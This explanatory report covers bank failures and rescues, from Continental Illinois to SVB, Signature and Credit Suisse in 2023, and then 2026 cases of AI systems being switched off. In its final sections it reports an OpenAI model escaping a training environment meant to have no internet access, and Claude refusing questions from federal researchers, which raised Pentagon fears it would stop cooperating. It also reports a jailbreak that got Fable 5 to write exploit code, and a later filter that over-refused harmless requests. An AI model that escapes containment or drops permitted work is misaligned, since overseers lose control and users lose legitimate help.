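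Helwege's main evidence comes from Philippe Jorion and Gaiyan Zhang, who studied the largest unsecured creditors of 251 bankrupt firms. Two years later, only 22 of these creditors had left the stock exchange, and none of them had caused another firm to fail. Helwege applies the same reasoning to Lehman Brothers, the case people most often cite for large-scale contagion. Lehman's largest listed creditor, a Japanese bank, was owed $463 million and had capital of $7.4 billion.

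The failure of Penn Square shows why the distinction matters. It had only $436 million in assets, about 1 percent of Continental's, and the FDIC let it fail in 1982. Investors then lost confidence in Continental, which nearly collapsed two years later. But Penn Square's failure mainly exposed Continental's losses rather than causing them. The losses came from bad loans, including those Continental had bought from Penn Square, and those loans would have been bad even if Penn Square had stayed open.

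Isaac told Congress that saving Penn Square through a merger might have forced the FDIC to buy back the loans Continental had bought. That would have helped Continental by moving its losses to the FDIC, without making the loans any better.

If several firms hold the same bad assets, rescuing the first doesn't repair the others. Helwege therefore prefers to let the first firm go through bankruptcy, which gives it time to sell its assets in an orderly way. If a whole industry is in trouble and the economy needs help, she would rather the government support financial firms broadly than rescue only the weakest. The Atlanta Fed followed a similar policy in 1930.

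But Mississippi also raises a problem for her argument, in which investors correctly infer that other banks are in trouble. If the northern banks that closed had all been insolvent, loans from St. Louis could not have saved them for long. The better record in the south suggests that depositors sometimes bring down banks that are sound enough to survive.

Continental is also a counterexample to Helwege's argument that heavy exposures should be rare because regulations stop banks from lending more than 15 percent of their capital to one borrower. Sixty-six banks had more than 100 percent of their capital in Continental, because the limit on loans didn't cover money placed with another bank. In 1991, Congress told regulators to restrict such exposures. Most of the bankrupt firms in Jorion and Zhang's sample were not financial firms. Helwege thinks that makes the evidence stronger, because a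 parts supplier may depend heavily on one carmaker, but evidence from such firms doesn't cover bank runs, which a parts supplier can't suffer.

### What a few disasters do to the average

Someone who accepts all of Helwege's evidence could still defend rescue, because a few large cascades may do most of the damage. If 250 failures each do one unit of damage and one failure does 1,000, that single failure accounts for 80 percent of the total. A researcher who studied only the other 250 would conclude that failures do little damage.

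The 251 bankruptcies can't rule this out. Even if they were all comparable and none caused a cascade, the true chance of a cascade could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is enough to matter for a very large firm. In the earlier Bear Stearns example, even a 1 percent chance could justify the loan if the feared damage was large enough. Few of the 251 firms had anything like Bear Stearns' role in the financial system, so they are even weaker evidence about the risk it posed.

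But this reply applies equally well to all 251 firms, and a government that rescued them all would have spent heavily to prevent cascades that never happened. Officials still need specific evidence that a particular firm is one of the few dangerous ones.

### How often failure spreads, and how

Most bank failures don't cause a cascade. More than 1,600 American banks closed or received FDIC help between 1980 and 1994, and no nationwide panic followed. This is partly because the authorities protected depositors at large banks. But in 1991 Congress made such protection harder to give. According to the FDIC, uninsured depositors went without full protection in 19 percent of cases from 1986 to 1991 and in 62 percent from 1992 to 1994. There was still no panic, though the test was mild, since the economy was recovering and the failing banks were not among the country's largest.

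The worst episodes, in the early 1930s and in 2007 and 2008, came when many firms were already losing money. This makes it hard to separate contagion from a shared cause. Both may have contributed, since a bank weakened by its own bad loans is more likely to fail when another bank does.

The evidence for contagion is strongest for runs by depositors and other lenders. Unpaid debts alone seem to bankrupt few creditors, except where small banks have concentrated their money in one large bank. But depositors can use those debts to judge which bank to leave next, as they did in Gujarat. Forced sales are harder to assess, because a fall in prices can cause the first failure as well as result from it.

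The loss of a service has received the least attention. Continental's 2,300 customer banks relied on it to handle payments as well as to keep their money safe. The congressional estimates covered only the money, and there seems to be no good estimate of how quickly those banks could have found another payments provider.

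## How were the rescue decisions of March 2023 made?

In March 2023, American and Swiss officials each had a few days to decide what to do about failing banks, and official reviewers later reconstructed both decisions in detail. In the United States, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March and Signature Bank on 12 March. On 19 March the Swiss government arranged the sale of Credit Suisse, one of about 30 banks that regulators treat as important to the global financial system, to UBS. In *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, calls the episode the most significant banking stress since the crisis that began in 2007.

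### A guarantee for every depositor

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets and mostly served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by an international group of regulators, customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion by the end of Thursday and were about to withdraw another $100 billion. Together these made up about four-fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday.

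About 88 percent of the remaining deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit or otherwise uninsured. The FDIC at first followed its normal rules. It protected insured deposits in full and promised uninsured depositors a partial payment within a week and a certificate for the rest. This was close to the "modified payoff" it was testing in 1984.

Officials abandoned that plan on Sunday. In *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023), they announced that all depositors could use all their money on Monday, at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature, which New York's regulator had closed on Sunday. The rescue protected only depositors. The banks' shareholders lost their investments, and most senior executives lost their jobs.

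To do this, officials needed the systemic risk exception. Since 1991 the FDIC has had to deal with each failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, and it can't protect uninsured depositors if that would increase the fund's losses. The exception lifts this rule if three authorities agree:

1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommends it in writing.
2. At least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board does the same.
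3. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, determines that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that other action would avoid or reduce the harm.

These conditions don't specify how likely or how large the harm must be. Congress relied more on accountability after the decision. The secretary must notify Congress within three days, other banks must repay any loss to the fund, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, must review the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) adds that a new law requires the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision.

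Officials had used the exception five times before, all during the 2008–2009 crisis, and none of those cases involved a bank that the FDIC had already taken over. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to such banks.

### What officials learned over the weekend

GAO auditors reviewed the agencies' emails, meeting records and working papers for *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). The FDIC and the Federal Reserve had given six reasons for using the exception. They expected depositors to leave other banks, those banks to run short of cash, loans to become scarcer, businesses to miss payrolls, investors to lose confidence in similar banks, and the wider economy to suffer. Most of these dangers depended on the first, a run on other banks.

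Officials had direct evidence that a run was starting. On Friday several banks with large uninsured deposits were struggling to meet withdrawals. Examiners spent the weekend asking banks how much money was leaving and who was taking it out, and found that companies had made several of the large withdrawals. An index of regional bank shares had just had its worst week since 2009.

The evidence about later effects was weaker. Federal Reserve staff relied partly on economic theory and past crises, and Treasury staff used balance sheets from the end of December. The Treasury also spoke to venture capital investors, and managers of similar banks contacted it. The investors and managers understood the danger well, but many stood to gain from a guarantee.

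GAO's account includes no estimate of how likely a cascade was or how much damage it would do. But officials could identify a way for the failure to spread and could see signs that it was spreading, which is roughly the standard of evidence Steel would require.

The first plan had also given officials a chance to learn by waiting. They let the first bank fail on Friday and watched depositors leave other banks, and on Sunday the two boards voted unanimously for the exception. But waiting may have made the run worse, because uninsured depositors everywhere knew after Friday that they could lose money.

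### How many other banks were exposed?

The best-known estimate came within days, when the economists Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru revalued American banks' assets at market prices and found them worth about $2 trillion less than the banks' accounts showed. Silicon Valley Bank's reliance on uninsured deposits was much more unusual than its losses, since about a tenth of banks had larger unrecognised losses relative to their size.

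They then estimated that almost 190 banks would have been unable to repay insured depositors if half of the uninsured money had left. Suppose a bank's assets are worth 80 at market prices, and it owes 60 to insured depositors and 30 to uninsured ones. If half the uninsured money leaves, the bank still has 65, which covers the insured deposits. If all of it leaves, the bank has only 50, which doesn't.

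That figure is the number of banks that could fail if they suffered a run, not a forecast of how many would suffer one. Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov, Philipp Schnabl and Olivier Wang pointed out that higher interest rates also help a bank whose depositors accept low interest, because it can earn more on their money than it pays them. This gain can offset the losses on its bonds, but it disappears if the depositors leave. A bank can therefore be solvent only as long as its depositors stay, like Banks X and Y in the earlier example.

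Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner later used records of payments between banks to identify which banks had runs. They found 22, far fewer than 190 but many more than had failed. Those that survived did so mostly by borrowing rather than selling securities. These results are strong evidence that the danger was real, but they can't show how many of the 22 would have failed without a guarantee and emergency loans, or how many other banks would have had runs.

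### What the guarantee cost and what it achieved

By 2026 the FDIC put the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion. It had moved about $208 billion of deposits from the two failed banks into temporary banks, and roughly $164 billion of this was uninsured. Without the guarantee, uninsured depositors would have lost about 10 cents on the dollar on average. A May 2023 estimate put Signature's share of the cost at only $1.6 billion, which implies a loss of about 3 cents on the dollar. The losses might have been larger if the FDIC had sold the assets during a wider panic. But as with Continental Illinois, a run on other banks and frozen customer accounts were more plausible dangers than the direct losses.

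The guarantee mostly moved an existing loss from depositors to other banks. The FDIC charged it to 110 banks with more than $5 billion each in uninsured deposits, reasoning that they had benefited most. Even if the full $16.7 billion counted as a new cost to society, it would have been worth paying to remove a 2 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage. Moral hazard is harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service notes that few people had previously considered either bank too big to fail, so the decision may have led large depositors elsewhere to expect the same protection.

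On 16 March Senator James Lankford asked the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, whether depositors at small banks in Oklahoma would be fully protected too. She replied that this would happen only if the same authorities found that a bank's failure would create systemic risk. Large depositors therefore had a reason to prefer large banks.

GAO concluded that the guarantee likely helped prevent further instability, but its evidence was mixed. Deposits at banks outside the largest 25 fell for two weeks and then began to recover. The price of insurance against default by similar regional banks kept rising until the end of March. Expected volatility in share prices jumped, but by less than it had several times in 2022.

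The Federal Reserve also announced a new lending programme on the same Sunday. Banks could borrow for up to a year against safe bonds at their face value, even if the bonds were worth less on the market, so they could pay depositors without selling at a loss. GAO's first review, *Bank Regulation*, reported about $74 billion of outstanding loans by 19 April. GAO says nobody can separate the programme's effects from those of the guarantee.

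First Republic, a San Francisco bank with similar weaknesses, failed on 1 May despite both measures. JPMorgan Chase bought it and took on all its deposits, so uninsured depositors lost nothing even though officials didn't use the exception. The FDIC expected the deal to cost its fund $13 billion, not much less than the guarantee for the two earlier banks.

Supervisors had identified numerous concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but had not taken formal enforcement action, according to another GAO review covered in Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23 may rest* (2024). Earlier action might have made the emergency choice unnecessary.

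### Credit Suisse had a plan

Swiss officials had much longer to prepare. Credit Suisse lost 32.3 billion Swiss francs (CHF) between 2012 and 2022 and paid CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses over the same period. In October 2022 a journalist's tweet about an unnamed failing bank set off rumours, and customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) describes how the Swiss regulator, FINMA, then began drafting an order to restructure the bank. FINMA, the central bank and the finance ministry also studied a takeover, bankruptcy and temporary nationalisation.

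FINMA's plan used a bail-in, which forces a bank's investors to pay for its recovery by turning some of its debt into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 85, bonds of 10 and equity of 5. After losing 8, it owes 95 but has only 92. If the regulator cancels the old shares and turns the bonds into new shares, the bank owes only the 85 in deposits and has equity of 7. The depositors are safe, and the former bondholders own the bank.

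The plan for Credit Suisse would have wiped out its shares and riskiest bonds and turned more than CHF 50 billion of other bonds into new shares. The central bank would have provided a CHF 100 billion credit line with a government guarantee. FINMA tested the plan with the bank's real figures in November and again in March, and calculated that the reopened bank would have equity of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what the rules required. It had also found a possible chief executive. American and British authorities said they were ready to support the plan, and by the evening of Saturday 18 March it needed only a signature.

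Ministers had received less preparation than the experts. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, cancelled a special meeting on the bank in November. Karin Keller-Sutter became finance minister in January, and her predecessor had told her that the situation was stable. Officials had estimated the economic cost of each option, but the whole Council first received the results on 18 March, and only verbally.

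Fear of alarming the public had also delayed some preparations. Credit Suisse avoided emergency loans from the central bank three times in late 2022, partly because it would have had to disclose them. The government held back a public guarantee for similar reasons.

### Why Switzerland chose the takeover

The final run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday 15 March, after the chairman of its largest shareholder ruled out investing more. That night the central bank and FINMA announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, but customers kept leaving. Officials set themselves a deadline of Sunday evening.

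For a takeover to go ahead, the two banks' boards had to accept the terms, foreign regulators had to cooperate, and a committee of parliament had to approve the state guarantees. The banks' shareholders would normally have voted, but the government removed that right by emergency decree. On Saturday, Credit Suisse suggested the asset manager BlackRock as another buyer, but BlackRock declined.

UBS knew how badly the government wanted a deal, and it negotiated mainly with the state rather than with Credit Suisse. It sent its conditions to officials, who rejected some of them. On Sunday Credit Suisse refused an offer of CHF 1 billion. The government increased its guarantees to UBS, which put more risk on taxpayers, partly to get a better price for the failing bank's owners. The final price was CHF 3 billion in UBS shares.

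Keller-Sutter later said she had had little choice given the possible economic damage, and that she didn't want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Officials feared that forcing losses on bondholders just after the American failures would spread panic. They also doubted that customers would trust the restructured bank. Credit Suisse was losing customers even though it met its capital requirements, so more capital might not have stopped them from leaving.

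Exchanging the bonds for shares also carried legal risks. American investors held many of the bonds, and the exchange would have counted as a sale under US securities law. Credit Suisse would have had to show that an exemption applied and give investors up-to-date financial information almost immediately.

These concerns were reasonable, but a Swiss expert group found that most of the foreign officials and private institutions it interviewed considered a global crisis much less likely than the Swiss authorities did. The Financial Stability Board spoke to representatives of 13 large investors. Most had expected Credit Suisse's shareholders and bondholders to take losses under the plan, and they saw the failure as specific to the bank. But they said this months later, when markets were calm.

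Some of the public argument also failed to distinguish bankruptcy from FINMA's restructuring plan. A sudden bankruptcy might have interrupted payments and frozen customers' money, but FINMA had designed its plan to keep the bank open, so the prospect of chaos after a bankruptcy was a weak reason to reject it. Officials also left out the restructuring on 17 March, when they told Credit Suisse that it could choose only between liquidation and a takeover by UBS. This may have been a negotiating tactic, since FINMA was still preparing the plan.

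The official reviews differ on what would have happened without a deal. FINMA told the Financial Stability Board that it would have carried out its plan. The parliamentary inquiry could not confirm this and concluded that the authorities had apparently not agreed on a second choice.

Both reviews were fairly favourable to the authorities. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) blamed the bank's directors and executives for the crisis and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused it. It considered the takeover appropriate and credited it with averting a possible international crisis, though nobody can test that claim. But it criticised FINMA for granting relief in 2017 that let the parent bank report stronger capital. Without that relief, the reported ratio would have fallen from 10 percent in 2019 to 5 percent in 2022, below the legal minimum, and the bank might have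 had to raise money while it still could. The Financial Stability Board concluded that the international rules for closing large banks were sound because the Swiss plan had been ready to use. However, the Board had helped to write those rules, and the plan's effect on markets remained untested.

### Were the costs of the Swiss rescue bounded?

The state support had clear limits, though they were very high for a country of Switzerland's size.

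| Swiss public support | Made available (CHF billion) | Used (CHF billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary emergency loans and short-term credit | 48 | 48 |
| Extra loans without collateral | 100 | 50 |
| Loans with a government guarantee | 100 | 70 |
| Guarantee against losses on Credit Suisse assets | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 257 | 168 |

The total was about a third of Switzerland's annual output. By August 2023 UBS had given up both government guarantees, and the federal government had collected fees without paying for any losses. This was partly luck, because the government would have owed up to CHF 9 billion if UBS's losses on the covered assets had been large enough.

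Less predictably, the rescue itself caused some contagion through its treatment of bondholders. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel about CHF 16 billion of its riskiest bonds, known as AT1 bonds, while shareholders received CHF 3 billion. Shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder does. The decision alarmed investors in similar bonds elsewhere, and authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the European Union made statements to reassure them.

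About 3,000 investors challenged the order. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in a test case that FINMA had acted unlawfully. The court reasoned that Credit Suisse still had enough capital, so the bond contracts' conditions for cancellation had not been met, and that the emergency decree didn't provide a valid legal basis either. It left open how to compensate the bondholders, and both FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. The bonds' market value just before the takeover was only about CHF 5 billion, so the amount of any compensation depends greatly on how a court measures the loss. After the ruling, it was also still unclear who would pay it.

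The rescue also made the next failure potentially more dangerous. Daily Sabah reported in December 2024 that the merged bank's balance sheet was larger than the entire Swiss economy. Swissinfo's *Parliamentary inquiry on Credit Suisse collapse blames mismanagement* notes that UBS is now the country's only bank of global importance, so no Swiss rival could take it over. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with its own capital, and estimated that this would require about $26 billion more. UBS called the proposal excessive. The extra capital would reduce the risk of failure, but part of its cost to the bank and its customers should be counted as a cost of the 2023 rescue.

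### Why did preparation not lead to a different choice?

The two countries prepared very differently, yet both chose rescue.

| | Silicon Valley Bank and Signature | Credit Suisse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official preparation | Silicon Valley Bank's first plan still under review; no plan for Signature | More than five months of work and an order ready to sign |
| Final decision period | About two days | Five days |
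| Shareholders | Lost their investments | Received CHF 3 billion in UBS shares |
| Main beneficiaries | Uninsured depositors | Depositors, shareholders and most bondholders |

Preparation still helped in both countries. The American authorities had little information about how to close these particular banks, but the FDIC had rehearsed setting up temporary banks and used that method to keep services running while shareholders took losses. In Switzerland, months of drafting made it possible to introduce the guaranteed loans within days. The restructuring plan also gave officials an alternative if UBS withdrew, although they may have weakened their bargaining position by making their preference for a takeover so clear.

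The Swiss plan covered practical matters, such as which bonds to convert and which foreign authorities had to cooperate. But officials couldn't predict how depositors and bondholders around the world would react on Monday, because no country had ever used such a plan on a bank of that kind. The takeover also had risks, but the authorities could expect customers to trust UBS. Fear of blame may also have made the untested option less attractive.

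The third case from that weekend was Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, which had assets of about £12 billion. The Bank of England had already decided that the subsidiary could go through an ordinary bank insolvency if it failed, and on Friday 10 March it announced that it intended to use that procedure. Several buyers came forward, and by Monday the Bank had used its legal powers to transfer the subsidiary's shares to HSBC for £1. The owner lost its investment, and customers kept access to their money.

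The British authorities could credibly threaten to let the bank fail because it was small and provided no service critical to the financial system, but they still preferred a sale once one was available. In Switzerland, UBS could assume that the government would go to great lengths to avoid closing Credit Suisse, and it obtained public guarantees in return for buying the bank. If UBS itself ever fails, there won't be another large domestic bank to buy it, and the Swiss government may have to choose between nationalisation and the kind of plan it declined to use in 2023.

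## What happened when AI systems were switched off?

Until 2026 there was little evidence about what happens when many users lose an embedded AI system at once. Two events that year provide some. Both involved Claude, a family of AI models sold by the American company Anthropic. In June a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer within hours. The Pentagon, meanwhile, took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems.

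### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality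 in real time. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone, including American customers.

*Grounded*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, reports that by 9:59 pm, programs that called either model were getting a "404" error, the standard code for something that can't be found, and a message pointing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government's letter had arrived less than five hours earlier, and customers had even less warning than Anthropic.

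Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a grace period for work in progress. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* reports that the programmer Simon Willison logged one last successful call to Fable 5 and then an error. A program written to use Fable 5 would have stopped at that point unless its developer had programmed a fallback. The interruption also affected people who had no direct contract with Anthropic. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it didn't know if or when access would return.

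Most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models, which kept working, and anyone who had used AI the week before had managed without Fable 5. But switching back could take some effort. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, pointed out that some business software adopts the latest model automatically. So a company could have come to depend on Fable 5 without deciding to. The firm also told clients to check their promises to customers, their data rules and any industry regulations before sending work to a different model.

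Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the work or money lost. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the public record consists mostly of error messages, complaints and legal advice, with no sign of a cascade. The absence of one is weak evidence about switch-offs in general, because the model had been available for only three days, a good substitute was ready, and the interruption began on a Friday evening.

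The organisations using Mythos 5 may have lost more. They had it because it was better than other models at finding weaknesses in software. The government let some American organisations use it again on 26 June. If attackers used a weakness in those two weeks that Mythos 5 would have found, it would be hard to trace the attack to the suspension.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it had disappeared. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which sent harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8 more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions too.

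### Was there a danger to remove?

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic tried to repeat this with other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If these findings are right, the switch-off removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic also argued that no company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak were a reason to recall one.

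Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal to gain from the result. The claim that government researchers agreed its safeguards were very strong also comes from Anthropic. The government said much less in public. Fortune (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, which doesn't explain what the danger was.

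Officials lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a filter that the company says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter may have solved a serious problem, or officials may have accepted a small fix for a small problem. They may also have had evidence they did not share. Outsiders can't estimate how much harm the suspension prevented or caused.

### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

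The US military had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first AI model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. During the negotiations, an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

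On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already built into its military platforms, according to an Associated Press report on PBS. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the same day that he would have Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies with ties to hostile countries. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the US military used Claude in that war.

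News reports date the designation anywhere from February to 5 March, mostly because they refer to different steps. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, Hegseth announced his intention on 27 February and made the legal decision on 3 March, when he signed the formal determination. The military news service Janes reports that Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon's public statement of 5 March that the designation was "effective immediately".

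The detailed instructions came in a memo dated 6 March and signed by the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes its terms. Commanders had 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using them on defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption. A unit requesting one had to show that the activity was critical to a national security operation and that "no viable alternative exists", and submit a plan for reducing the risk.

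The memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", yet let warfighters keep using Claude for six months during a war. Perhaps officials didn't think the danger was immediate. They may also have judged that losing Claude overnight would be more dangerous than keeping it, which is the reasoning behind a bank rescue.

### Back to spreadsheets

In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff and contractors for an article carried by Military Times. Some staff had already stopped using Claude. One official said people were now searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had previously done for them. Programmers had lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and some faced losing the automated agents they had built to sift data.

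The hardest system to change was Maven, which the software company Palantir runs to organise intelligence and help identify targets. It relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to switch to a different model and rebuild parts of its software.

Any replacement also needed security approval. One contractor thought recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. These were informal estimates from people whose business is affected by such rules, and the longer one proved too pessimistic for at least some of the work. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported an official estimate from Cameron Stanley, the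 Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to other models.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Officials and contractors also had to decide whether to commit to a rival model or keep the option of returning quickly to Claude.

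By contrast, two civilian agencies, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, said within hours of Trump's order that they were dropping Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The health department had given Claude to all its staff only in December, under a deal that cost each agency $1 a year. Its deputy AI chief told staff that the department would disable Claude but keep their past conversations. A chatbot that employees have used for three months is much easier to give up than one that other software depends on.

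### The rulings and the October accounts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation under the first law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude.

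The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a federal agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during a battle. The court thought that fear was reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm.

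The Pentagon was therefore removing Claude partly because it feared that Claude might stop working for it without warning. That fear grows as the military relies more on the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. The law firm added in November that Anthropic was challenging the ruling.

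The Pentagon took longer than planned to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September, after both deadlines had passed, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work would soon be on other systems. On Monday 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC also cited several people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline).

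Both accounts could be true if the last systems changed over in those few days. However, the Pentagon gave its statement only after the BBC asked about continued use, and offered no evidence. MeriTalk received the same statement for its article *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a less absolute answer later, on 20 November, when a CNBC interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) has the exchange. His answer leaves room for other uses, perhaps of the Mythos models, which he had described in May as a separate matter that the whole government was handling. The Pentagon has probably taken Claude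 out of its main military systems, but it isn't clear that it has stopped using Claude entirely.

### Hours and months

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude in the Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In use before the order | 3 days | Since 2024 |
| Legal tool | Export control with immediate effect | Ban on defence purchases and use, with a phase-out |
| Reason given | A way past the safeguards | Fear that the model or its maker would refuse military work |
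| Fallback | An older Claude model, ready at once | Rival models that needed approval, or manual work |
| Time from order to removal | Under 5 hours | About 7 months |
| What happened next | Fable 5 returned after 19 days | Still excluded in November |

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows these systems are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but the two events differ in too many ways besides embedding to show how much of the delay it caused.

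The orders set different timetables. Anthropic would have broken the law by leaving Fable 5 on for foreign users over the weekend, whereas the Pentagon was allowed to keep using Claude for six months. An office with a six-month deadline has little reason to finish in two months, especially if it expects a settlement or a court victory to cancel the removal. The removal took roughly 220 days, and only about the last 35 were past the deadline.

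Anthropic's control over the model also differed. Anthropic itself could switch off Fable 5. The Pentagon's version of Claude ran on classified networks and inside another company's software, and the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate that version once it was in place. The urgency differed as well. A security alarm is a reason to act quickly, but a contract dispute can wait, and commanders at war have a strong reason to keep the tools they have.

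The two times in the table also measure different things, since five hours is how long it took to turn a model off and seven months is how long it took to replace one while it was still running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system does work worth 100 a day, an older model could do 95 of it, and staff with spreadsheets could do 40. If the system were off for 19 days and the older model was ready to take over, the loss would be 5 a day, or 95 in total. If the system were lost overnight and staff had only spreadsheets for the 220 days it takes to install a replacement, the loss would be 60 a day, or 13,200 in total. Keeping the system on until the replacement is ready avoids that loss, though someone still has to pay for the replacement and bear the danger in the meantime.

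The military mostly took the last course, so its experience doesn't show what a sudden switch-off would have done. Claude was still in use for most of the war in Iran, so the lack of any reported disaster there is not evidence that the military could have done without it.

A better comparison is between the Pentagon and the civilian agencies, which received the same order about the same supplier on the same day. The health department began disabling Claude immediately, while the Pentagon needed months. The Pentagon was also at war and had a longer deadline, but Trump allowed the longer deadline because the technology was already part of military platforms. This is some evidence that embedding a system slows its removal, partly because the people in charge allow more time.

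### OpenAI's pause

A developer can also choose to switch off its own systems. In September 2026 an OpenAI model that was still in training got out of an environment that was meant to have no internet access, and contacted another company's chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools such as web browsers.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended the pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that internal use of the models resumed the same day. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and says it will continue to do so until it has adequate safeguards.

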